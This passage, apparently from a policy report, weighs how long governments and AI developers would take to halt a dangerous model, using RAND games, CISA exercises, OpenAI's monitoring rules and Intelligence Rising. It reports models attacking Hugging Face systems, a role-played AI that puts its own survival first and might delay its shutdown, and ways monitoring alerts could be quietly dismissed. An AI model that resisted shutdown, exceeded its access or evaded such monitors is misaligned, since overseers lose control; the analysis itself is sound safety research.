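This obstacle affects political approval, which better evidence would not necessarily speed up. Strong evidence that FlowGPT was dangerous would also suggest that the government had backed the wrong company or supervised it poorly. A minister reluctant to act could ask for another assessment, and the developer would have a strong incentive to supply a reassuring one. That reluctance would then lengthen verification as well. The invented timetable in the first section treats the durations of verification and approval as independent, which they probably wouldn't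 be here.

State backing might also make a halt quicker, because a government that funds a company has regular contact with its managers and can threaten to stop paying. RAND found that acting can do political damage and that public money is useful as leverage, but the sessions can't show which would matter more.

The players were officials, so they could describe the political damage without having to face voters. The sessions show that senior officials expect ministers to hesitate in this position, but they give little evidence of whether the hesitation would last an afternoon or a month.

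Few European governments are in this position today. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI value chain, and Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the EU to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. If criminals were misusing an American model, a Dutch Cabinet would face less embarrassment but also have much less control. It could try to restrict the model's use in the Netherlands, but anything more would require action by the company or the US government.

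However, governments may move closer to the FlowGPT scenario. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that Europe's cyberdefenders need alternatives because the American government can cut off access to technology on its own. It also notes that the growth of companies such as France's Mistral strengthens the political case for European AI. A government that follows this advice would gain some of the control that the FlowGPT Cabinet had in turn one, along with the same reasons not to use it.

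### An order that no company can carry out

The second turn involves an open-weight model as capable as FlowGPT. Criminals can download it and run it on their own or rented computers without an account with its developer. RAND reports that officials found such a model harder to monitor, and that it was harder to safeguard.

The new open-weight model also reduces the number of attacks the Cabinet can prevent by withdrawing FlowGPT. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals launch 100 attacks a day with FlowGPT, that the open-weight model comes out on day 20, and that criminals can immediately use it for nine in ten of those attacks. A Cabinet that withdraws FlowGPT on day 3 prevents 100 attacks a day for 17 days, or 1,700 in total, but only ten a day from day 20. A Cabinet that acts on day 25 prevents only ten a day from the start, because criminals can already use the open-weight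 model for the rest.

Speed in turn one therefore helps only until an equivalent model becomes available. The government does not control that date and probably does not know it. Even the quick Cabinet gains only 17 days, which it would need to use to protect the systems that the criminals will attack next.

There is no halting time for the open-weight model itself, because no order would fully stop it. A government could tell websites to remove the weights, ask cloud companies not to run them and prosecute people who misuse them. These steps might reduce the number of attacks, but anyone with a copy could keep using it. A single order could have stopped the model only before its release, which may have happened in a country where the Cabinet has no authority.

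The Cabinet would also have a new reason to keep FlowGPT running, because defenders use capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. When European banks had no access to Mythos, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said it was even more critical that they act at once, according to Raconteur. Withdrawing FlowGPT after the open-weight model came out might take a defensive tool away from banks and hospitals while criminals kept an equivalent. The developer could argue that the withdrawal would only help a less careful rival, as the company leadership does in Wasil and colleagues' case. Here, the rival would already exist.

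International cooperation matters more in this turn. A Cabinet could withdraw a domestic model without asking anybody abroad, but copies of the open-weight model might be running in dozens of countries. RAND reports that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis and that the officials wanted multilateral arrangements that could start quickly. The officials also debated whether to share intelligence only with a small group of trusted countries or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. A small group can probably agree sooner and keep secrets better, but it may leave out the countries where the attackers are.

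As in Robot Insurgency, nobody seems to have played a foreign government, so the judgment "too slow" probably reflects how long officials expect such talks to take. That expectation deserves some weight, since senior officials have probably dealt with other governments before.

Other responses don't require foreign consent. The players thought specific, practical information for the people most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. Britain has shown that a government can issue advice fairly quickly. Two days after the AI Security Institute published its Mythos results, the government sent business leaders an open letter on the risks and how to respond, as Farrell describes. This was about eight days after Anthropic's announcement. The letter did not stop anyone from running a model.

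### Would agreed thresholds have saved time?

RAND lists pre-agreed escalation thresholds among the priorities that came out of the sessions. The argument for them is that officials without thresholds lost time working out whether they had a crisis. That is a sensible reason to write some, and it comes from people who would have to use them.

The sessions cannot show whether agreeing on thresholds in advance would save time, or how much. RAND's summary describes no session in which the players started with agreed thresholds, so there is no comparison. The threshold debate was also only one of seven issues that dominated the discussion (RAND introduces them as six), and RAND does not rank them by the time they took. If the players spent five minutes on the threshold and forty on the national champion, settling the threshold in advance would have saved little time.

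RAND presents the findings of all three sessions together, so we can't tell from them whether one Cabinet settled the question faster than another. The countries differ in ways that could matter. France was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes and Germany has since set up its own institute, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, which does not mention a Dutch one. France also has Mistral, which may have made it easier, or more painful, for its officials to imagine acting against a national champion. The same issues came up in all three sessions, which is some evidence that they don't depend on one country's institutions, though the players were all responding to the same scenario.

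Thresholds could also shift the argument to whether they have been met. Suppose a government has agreed that it faces a national crisis once AI-assisted attacks disable three hospitals in a week. Officials would still have to establish that the attackers used AI, and they might need the developer's records to do it. Ministers who wanted to protect the developer could dispute the count. If the attackers hit water companies instead, someone would have to decide whether a rule about hospitals applied. A low threshold would reduce such disputes, but ministers would be called in for many minor incidents and might stop taking the alarm seriously.

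What governments agree to do once a threshold is crossed also matters. The thresholds that RAND recommends mark when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Crossing one might bring the Cabinet together sooner, but ministers would still have to decide what to do about FlowGPT, with the same doubtful assessments and political consequences. The EU's 2025 Cyber Blueprint sets out roles and responsibilities in a cyber crisis, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU's first cyber defence test* (2026). Clear roles would help coordination, but a Cabinet would still have to decide when misuse of a model justifies withdrawing it.

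An automatic suspension, of the kind that RAND's economic games suggest, would remove the champion's advantage, because the model would no longer keep running if the government did nothing. Governments would probably find such a rule harder to adopt for a company they had funded, and it would have no effect on an open-weight model after its release.

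## Incident drills run by governments and companies

People in an incident drill do their own jobs, whereas the players in RAND's sessions acted as Cabinet members, and few of them had ever held such a post. In a drill, a security engineer looks up the government's number in the contact list she would use in a real incident and follows her company's written procedure. Similarly, staff in a fire drill walk down the actual stairs, so their time is a fair estimate of how long the building takes to empty.

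When people actually perform a step in a drill, the time it takes is real elapsed time. If a duty officer calls the listed number and nobody answers for forty minutes, an estimate of the time to halt should include those forty minutes.

A drill can only rehearse steps that someone has already written down. It can time a phone call or a shutdown command, but it is much less useful for finding out what a President would do about a danger that has no procedure. Policy games are meant for that. Many exercises fall between the two, with real employees describing what they would do.

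### The federal exercise of June 2024

On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies. It was the federal government's first, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. More than 50 experts from government and industry took part in the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the companies that sent people.

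The participants worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. The scenario had three modules of at most 80 minutes each. In each module, the organisers gave participants new information about the incident, called "injects", and questions to discuss. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the scenario included a phishing campaign that used AI and an attacker who tricked an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model into the company's systems.

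WaterISAC notes that the scenario document also lists the outcomes the organisers wanted from each discussion. This suits training, because a facilitator can steer a group that has missed the point. It would make any timings harder to interpret, because the facilitator would partly set the group's pace.

Most of CISA's questions concerned notification. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims, which include finding out what the government, companies and foreign partners need to tell one another when an attack involves AI, and how well companies' existing procedures handle an incident that unfolds in several stages. The participants also had to work out what counts as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge, told CyberScoop that part of the job was establishing a shared vocabulary with companies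 new to this kind of cooperation. Confusion over what counts as an AI incident would delay reports, because staff can't promptly report an incident they don't recognise.

The clearest result was a better idea of whom to contact. Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA identify the right people at the companies, and helped the companies identify the right people in government. This implies that in mid-2024 neither side could be sure of reaching the right person. That gap is easy to fix, but contact lists go out of date when people change jobs.

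CISA used lessons from its first exercise to draft a playbook for handling AI security incidents, then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Timing both exercises would have allowed a comparison of groups with and without a playbook, which neither RAND's American nor its European sessions offer. The comparison would have been rough because different people took part. CISA has posted only the first scenario, with no results or timings from either exercise.

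None of CISA's stated objectives for the exercise involves deciding to stop an AI system. If an employee has installed a malicious model, the company can fix the problem by deleting it or disconnecting the affected machines, without asking anyone. The exercise is therefore useful evidence on the reporting step but provides almost none on the later steps, where a government would have to confront a developer.

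### A suspected loss of control, with China in the room

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation that came closer to a halt decision but was much less like a drill. It took place in Washington during a symposium on emerging technologies at Johns Hopkins University. Players took assigned roles, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the Chinese government.

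In the exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and hints that China might have achieved AGI. Each addition gives officials another reason to hesitate. If a foreign service has tampered with the laboratory's model, the government may want to preserve evidence and keep its suspicions secret, whereas an accident calls for telling other laboratories quickly. If China may already have AGI, stopping an American laboratory looks riskier.

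The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and contain the system. They also faced conflicting priorities and blind spots between agencies. Similar problems arose in Robot Insurgency, although this exercise, unlike that one, had players representing China. The institute does not describe what those players did or whether any team proposed stopping the laboratory's model, and it did not publish how long any decisions took.

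One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and he doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The organisers concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. The exercise supports the conclusion about ambiguity, since the players had trouble with it, but the organisers set the speed themselves.

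Public safety officials took part in a more practical exercise that January at an emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) says the scenarios used existing AI tools and covered threats to 911 services, from slower responses to long outages. Nobody had to decide whether to halt an AI system, and the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI rules, gives no timings. The officials could still have helped with such a decision, because Robot Insurgency players wanted estimates of how a wide shutdown would affect the public, and the people who run a 911 centre could say which of their systems would fail.

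### OpenAI's promise of safety drills

AI developers are better placed than governments to drill a halt, because they control the training runs and the deployed models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023 as its first set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called for similar safety drills at a recommended minimum of once a year. The drills were meant to prepare the company for "fast-moving emergency scenarios" by turning default responses into "muscle memory".

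The company also wanted the drills to test how its response would hold up under its own business and cultural pressures. That would have been the most valuable part. With practice, engineers can get faster at shutting down a computer cluster, but in Wasil and colleagues' case the delay comes from executives who don't want to lose a race, and a drill without them would not reveal it.

Under the 2023 framework, a Preparedness team watches for risks and reports to a Safety Advisory Group, whose chair sends a recommendation to the company's leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. If a severe risk develops quickly, the team can request a "fast track", in which the advisory group handles the report urgently. The leadership can also decide without the group, so one person can make the decision alone. The framework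 does not define "urgently" in hours, and a drill would have been a natural way to estimate the time needed.

The advisory group could call for a drill, but the leadership decided whether to hold it, unless the board overruled them. The leaders could therefore refuse a drill that would have tested whether they were willing to stop.

OpenAI dropped the commitment sixteen months later. The changes listed in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. OpenAI called this "a more durable approach". That is partly right, because the scenario in an annual drill can become outdated within months in a field that changes this quickly. But red-teaming mostly tests whether a safeguard holds, while a drill tests what people do after one has failed, so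 a company could become very good at finding holes in its defences without learning how long its executives take to stop a model.

The same 2025 document made it more likely that OpenAI would need to stop development. It says that if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, meaning it could open up an entirely new route to severe harm, OpenAI will halt further development of that model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The same revision gave practising for emergencies a lower priority.

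OpenAI may have held drills in those sixteen months or since then, but its 2025 framework does not report any. The framework's only reference to safety drills is the line that lowers their priority.

Three months after that revision, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers set up clear escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to make sure they work. It also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Drill organisers therefore have to announce that the trigger has occurred, so the response is timed from a moment that real staff might have argued about for days.

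### Half an hour to raise the alarm, half an hour to rule it out

In August 2026, OpenAI set itself time limits that a drill could check. The month before, its models had attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new monitoring uses classifiers, small programs that sort activity into harmless and suspicious, to inspect the model's internal state at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which search the sequence of actions for things like unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

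OpenAI sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If those 30 minutes start when the alert arrives, the decision to pause should come at most an hour after the concern surfaces, including up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach the teams. Carrying out the pause would take additional time.

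Under this rule, OpenAI has decided in advance that any doubt remaining after 30 minutes counts in favour of pausing, so staff don't need to prove that the model did anything wrong. In the FlowGPT exercise, by contrast, the model kept running for as long as ministers were unsure.

However, the rule covers only training and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability can use tools and, since August, any use of tools by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The teams pause only the affected activity, which could be a single evaluation among thousands. The leadership would presumably still decide whether to withdraw a model from customers or halt a company's largest training run. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

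The 30-minute limits are targets. Outsiders can learn from them what the company wants, but staff could miss them without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teams get 40 serious alerts a week and can't clear two of them in time. They then have to interrupt a colleague's work twice a week, nearly always for nothing. After a few months, someone may start marking doubtful alerts as false positives at minute 29, and the records would show no missed limits.

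If the security team secretly planted an alert that imitated a real violation and staff dismissed it, the company would know that its verification had become a formality. One such test a year would not be enough. Even if staff responded correctly three years running, they could still be missing more than 60% of real violations, because a team that bad would get three in a row right about one time in twenty. The company would need about 60 planted alerts without a miss to be similarly confident that the miss rate is below 5%. At one a week, that would take a little over a year and cost far less than gathering 50 experts in Virginia.

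OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That gave the company an opportunity to bring drills back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI said in November it now monitors most internal and external uses of its models. Wider monitoring will probably produce more alerts for people to judge, so the need for drills has grown.

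### Which intervals a drill could time

| Interval | How a drill could time it | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Concern surfaces to alert | Plant a harmless imitation of a violation | OpenAI's target of 30 minutes |
| Alert to decision to pause | Don't tell staff that the alert is planted | OpenAI's target of 30 minutes |
| Company's decision to report until it reaches an official who can act | Ring the real contact, including at night | None from CISA's two exercises |
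| Request for a halt to leadership's decision | Send a mock case through the fast track | "Urgently", in OpenAI's frameworks |
| Order to effective stop | Stop a small training run or withdraw a test model | None in OpenAI's 2025 framework |

The last interval depends on the kind of halt being drilled. A developer can stop a training run and resume it from a saved copy, so the main cost of a drill is idle computers. If a cluster costs $200,000 an hour (an invented figure), a one-hour stop costs little compared with the whole run. Withdrawing a popular model would annoy customers, so a company would probably rehearse on a test model, without the customer complaints that might make its managers hesitate. To rehearse shutting down escaped copies, a security team could hide harmless programs on other machines and time how long colleagues take to find them. Real agents might be avoiding the search,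 so the drill would give a lower limit on the time needed.

Drills also make participants look faster than they would be in a real incident. People who know a drill is coming stay near their phones, and everyone in Reston had set aside the morning or afternoon for it. An unannounced call on a Sunday night would give a longer and more accurate time. Approval times are distorted most, because an executive who approves a mock halt gives up nothing. I expect a drill's approval time to be much too short even when its time for the phone calls is about right.

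OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests that the company could collect some of these numbers in its ordinary work. Its examples of ways to judge safeguards include the time staff take to patch a known way round a model's defences, human monitoring teams' record of meeting promised response times, and studies of whether trained people act on a monitor's warning before significant harm occurs. OpenAI does not commit to using these methods, but they would yield real elapsed times without a staged emergency.

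### What stays secret

CISA did not reveal the simulated incident at first, which Axios calls standard practice for tabletop exercises. The scenario was published within days, and by 18 June WaterISAC was encouraging its members to reuse it. Another organisation could now time its own run of the same scenario and publish the results.

Organisers have decent reasons to keep the results of these exercises private. A company will be franker about a failed procedure if its competitors and regulators won't read about it, and an attacker could take advantage of knowing that a particular laboratory takes six hours to respond at weekends. Outsiders therefore see the exercises' aims and a few favourable quotations from participants, but not the missed calls and disputes over authority, which are recorded only in the after-action reports, if at all.

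Security is a weaker reason for withholding every number. OpenAI has already said publicly that its staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so publishing how often they meet that limit would give an attacker little more help. A company could also report a range, or let an outside auditor confirm that it met its target in nine drills out of ten. A government would learn more from either about how long a halt takes than it does from CISA's list of objectives.

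## Intelligence Rising, a game between rival states and companies

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University have developed since 2017, brings together players representing rival states and companies. Neither CISA nor OpenAI can rehearse getting a rival to stop as well. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted China's help, but the exercise had no one playing China who could refuse.

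Players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams represent the governments of the United States and China, and the other two represent technology companies, typically an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent. The teams compete through about a decade of fictional history, usually until someone develops radically transformative AI (RTAI), the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

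### How a turn works

The teams begin each turn by negotiating. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results at once.

A team gets two policy actions per turn and can try almost anything, such as passing a law, signing a treaty, hacking a rival or sending troops. It can keep only one of the two secret, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players. Teams have scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, which affect how well their actions work. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, counting each 5 or 6 as a success, and then narrates what happened.

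Separately, each team assigns its AI researchers every turn to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. A team can also research in secret, so its rivals may not know how far it has got. New products bring money or power, but they also cause problems such as misinformation, which teams can reduce with policy actions.

A team that reaches the top of the tree can deploy RTAI, and a dice roll then decides whether the system is safe. If two teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 49% if both teams deployed and 70% if one halted.

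A team wins if it develops RTAI safely, or if it stays three points ahead of everyone else on one of its four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops RTAI without enough safety measures or if a shared score for global stability reaches zero. Players therefore have a reason to develop RTAI, while a halt only improves their chance of avoiding the shared loss.

### Two years per turn

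According to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, each round represents two years and games often span ten to fourteen years. A round takes about half an hour to play, so one minute of play represents about 24 days. At that rate, the 48 hours within which Wasil and colleagues want an emergency halt would pass in about five seconds.

The game therefore can't show whether a halt takes two days or eighteen months, because both fit inside one turn. At most, it can show whether players need one turn or several, and that depends on how much time the designers assign to a turn. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes earlier games with turns of one or two years. *agi development role playing game*, a player's forum post, describes a variant with three-year rounds in which teams had 20 minutes to negotiate.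 The same 20 minutes of negotiation could represent one year or three.

Failed dice rolls add delay in steps of one turn, or two years. If the American team tries to take control of a company and the roll fails, it can't try again until the next turn, however long a real court case would have lasted.

### Forty-three games, mostly from memory

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study.

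| Who played | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-profits | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| People attending conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Others | 3 |

The conference games had 20 to 60 participants, and the rest usually had 8 to 12. All five conferences belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. The list has no category for governments. Most people who played a president had probably never worked for one, as in three of RAND's four Robot Insurgency sessions.

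The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, by how prominent they had been. They completed it for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated a game, gave each of the others a summary of their own forms as a reminder. The three facilitators then listed their insights separately, and Saeri led a session to sort the insights into themes.

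The resulting study mostly describes frequency in words such as "usually" and "in most games". The 17 forms cover only 40% of the games, so even if every form recorded a broken treaty, a claim about "most" would still depend on what three people remembered. The facilitators had also written reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. The facilitators do not list how long negotiations or decisions took among the things the forms recorded.

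### Governments that fall behind

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. Government teams reacted to harms after the products were out and struggled to invent new kinds of regulation. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were pursuing radically transformative AI (RTAI). In one example, global stability started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed problems and hostile moves between the United States and China.

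Players found that companies raced ahead, but the designers partly built this result into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that, unless governments act early, "companies will race ahead and generate concerns which states then need to deal with".

All teams commit to their moves at the same time, which adds to the effect. A government can't respond to a new product's harms until the following turn unless it predicted them or a company warned it, so even the fastest response the rules allow may come two years late.

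The limit of two policy actions also affects governments more than companies, because regulating uses up an action and research does not. If the companies' products caused three new problems every turn (an invented number), a government that used both its actions to fix two of them would still fall one problem further behind each turn. The American team also faces an election every second turn, and it sometimes used its actions in the turn before only to help its party win. In such a turn, it would fall three problems further behind.

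The designers introduced the limit to make attention scarce, as it is for real presidents. But nobody has counted how many AI problems a government can handle in two years, so the limit of two is a guess. The designers also chose the pace of AI, setting it faster than their own median forecasts so that players would take rapid progress seriously. They were surprised when the technology tree matched real progress through 2024 reasonably well. That match gives some support for the speed of the game's companies, but it isn't evidence on whether its governments are too slow.

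Within these limits, players could still have spent their two actions on future dangers, but most did not. When governments acted strongly on safety early in a game, their attention sometimes drifted to other goals in later turns. This drift is better evidence than the general lag because the rules did not require it, and it would matter for any halt that a government has to keep renewing.

In 2023, the designers added a "Policy Tree" that reflects research on how to govern frontier AI. The study excludes the games that used it. Comparing those games with the ones in the study could show how much of the slowness came from players having to invent regulation on the spot, much like comparing groups with and without a playbook.

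### Who can order a company to stop

The American team found it harder than the Chinese team to take control of its companies. This difference is partly built into the game's rules. When an American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The facilitators treat nationalisation as acceptable in China.

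Other differences came from the players. People playing China and Tencent spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although nobody had told them to. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. When the United States formed a partnership with its companies, the companies often kept the final decision on deploying RTAI. An American president would then have to persuade a company that was close to winning before a halt could begin.

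In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy RTAI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. This is unusually direct evidence, because the question was about halting deployment and many of the players already worried about AI safety. However, the session was about to end, so a team that waited might never get another turn, whereas a real company could delay for three months and still launch its product. The result suggests that a company close to its goal will be reluctant to stop voluntarily, though probably less reluctant than the teams in the game.

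Some teams paused AI development before reaching RTAI to leave time for checking safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these teams often avoided a catastrophe, but add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. They don't report how many games included a pause or how many turns it took to agree on one. Those numbers would have been the study's most useful evidence on how long a decision to halt takes, even though each turn covers two years.

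### Signing a slowdown and breaking it

In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. The facilitator could then use an optional rule, the defection check, to ask each party in secret whether it would keep the agreement or cheat. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verifying that their rivals kept their promises. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated.

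Someone can cheat in most games even if most players are trustworthy. If four parties sign and each independently has an 80% chance of complying, all four comply only 41% of the time. A question that explicitly offers the chance to cheat may also give players the idea.

Deception was common without the check too. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until the necessary safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Independent audits of the companies could have exposed such cheating, but teams rarely prioritized them. A government measuring its own response might record the halt as complete on the day of the signing, but the halt has not taken effect if a rival continues its research in secret.

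Sides without an agreement to rely on sometimes tried to force a halt. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI, for instance through a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's research. Players also disrupted chip supplies, often through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. These disruptions generally slowed AI development without stopping it, and they increased mistrust. Force can be faster than negotiation because it doesn't require the rival's consent, but in these games it often led to a wider conflict and gave teams a reason to rush deployment.

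### Talks in the last half hour

When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often ended in negotiations between the two states. These talks were rushed and usually failed to produce an arrangement that satisfied both sides. When the two states did draft an agreement, one of them often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes.

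A halt is hard to agree on partly because a promise to stop doesn't settle what happens afterwards. The state that is behind fears that whoever deploys RTAI first will dominate it permanently. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires each state to guarantee the other's independence and values in advance. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce that guarantee against a state that already had RTAI. To make it credible, the two governments would have to let each other inspect some of their most sensitive technology. A temporary halt should be easier to agree on, but the leading state may refuse even a short one if it doesn't know what it will get in return.

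The time pressure in these talks came mostly from the limited playing time. The last turn represents two years, long enough for serious diplomacy, but the players had about half an hour for the whole round. Their failure to reach a deal is reasonable evidence about leaders who have a few hours or days to negotiate, but much weaker evidence about leaders who have two years, as in the game's scenario. The facilitators could test the effect of playing time by giving some groups an extra hour for the final negotiation.

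Avin and colleagues found that agreements came more easily when cooperation began early, but also when players recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. If the second pattern holds, a nearby danger gives rivals more reason to cooperate, and sometimes to forgive earlier spying or sabotage, but leaves them little time to work out how to check on each other. That pattern comes from a small number of early games, so the later failures deserve more weight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chance comes from years of building trust, followed by treaties with strict verification. RAND's players had less ambitious reasons for wanting a channel to Beijing before a crisis, but they too were trying to avoid having to negotiate without any groundwork.

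### Why the facilitators still trust the patterns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the game's designers may have pushed its stories in particular directions because they also ran it. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They regularly exchanged lessons from their games, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also resolved some actions differently, including attempts to nationalise a company.

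The game also leaves out much of the real industry. Small start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that such companies were producing some of the best AI systems. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America.

The facilitators give reasons to take the patterns seriously anyway. At least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge of AI development or governance, which they think made the moves more realistic. They also argue that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI, so a game with four teams can still produce plausible stories. Early versions included extra teams that had no advanced AI research and no direct authority over it, and these teams had little effect on the outcome.

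The players' expertise is a better reason to trust how they play companies than how they play governments, because someone who works on AI governance may never have seen a Cabinet make a decision. The early experiments with other teams are better evidence of who wins the race than of how long a halt takes, because a court or a foreign regulator could hold up an order for months without changing which country reaches RTAI first.

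Avin and colleagues also cite experiments in which role-players predicted the decisions in real conflicts far more accurately than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Role-players could still predict a decision correctly but misjudge how long it would take.

### What a live rival adds

In RAND's sessions, the American players could recommend cooperation with China and move on, but in Intelligence Rising the American team has to find out what the Chinese team wants in exchange, which may be something the Americans can't give. The Chinese team can also keep talking while its researchers work in secret. If the leading team is two turns from RTAI, a rival that drags out the talks for one turn has used up half the remaining time, possibly without refusing anything.

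These responses affect the order of the steps in a halt decision. A government that expects deception will want to verify the rival's promise before it stops its own laboratories, and the rival will want the same. Each then waits for the other, and neither can shorten the delay on its own by working faster. A single team might predict this problem, but it can't discover what would make the other side halt first.

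Including a rival also makes the game longer. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher says his team spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and "it just doesn't work". A game takes about four to five hours, or three in a shortened version, compared with two for a RAND session. The extra length makes it harder to recruit the senior officials whose reactions would be most informative.

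The portrayal of China in these games usually reflects a Western view. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore, while eight were fully remote. None took place in mainland China. The facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Players usually made China the steadier and more safety-minded of the two governments. They may be right, but a real American negotiator could meet a Chinese counterpart with quite different priorities.

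Elections also make the American side hard to play. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and the study found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements. Elections come every two turns, so talks that last longer than one turn will often still be under way when one is held. The new president may want to start again, so the Chinese team has a reason to wait for the result before signing.

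## The AI Futures Project's exercises and its plan for a slowdown

A round of Intelligence Rising covers two years, which is too long to follow a crisis that could be over within a single round. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs an exercise whose rounds cover a few months at most. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group.

The AI Futures Project also writes scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is about how governments could slow that race. The exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace of the exercises, so if the same timing appears in both, it counts as only one piece of evidence.

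### A dozen people and some dice

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session with about a dozen players. One played the US President, another played the President's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round took thirty minutes and simulated a few months.

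Adler played the AI. Its abilities grew from round to round at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so the players could not discover that progress was slower than the designers thought. He rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

Because of the dice, this exercise has an uncertainty that RAND's scripted sessions lack. In some runs the AI follows human intentions, so a halt would sacrifice a great deal and prevent nothing. Players who want a halt must argue for it without knowing which kind of AI they have, as people at a real laboratory would.

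Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A real system trying to delay its own shutdown would probably do so more skilfully than a person assigned the role that afternoon.

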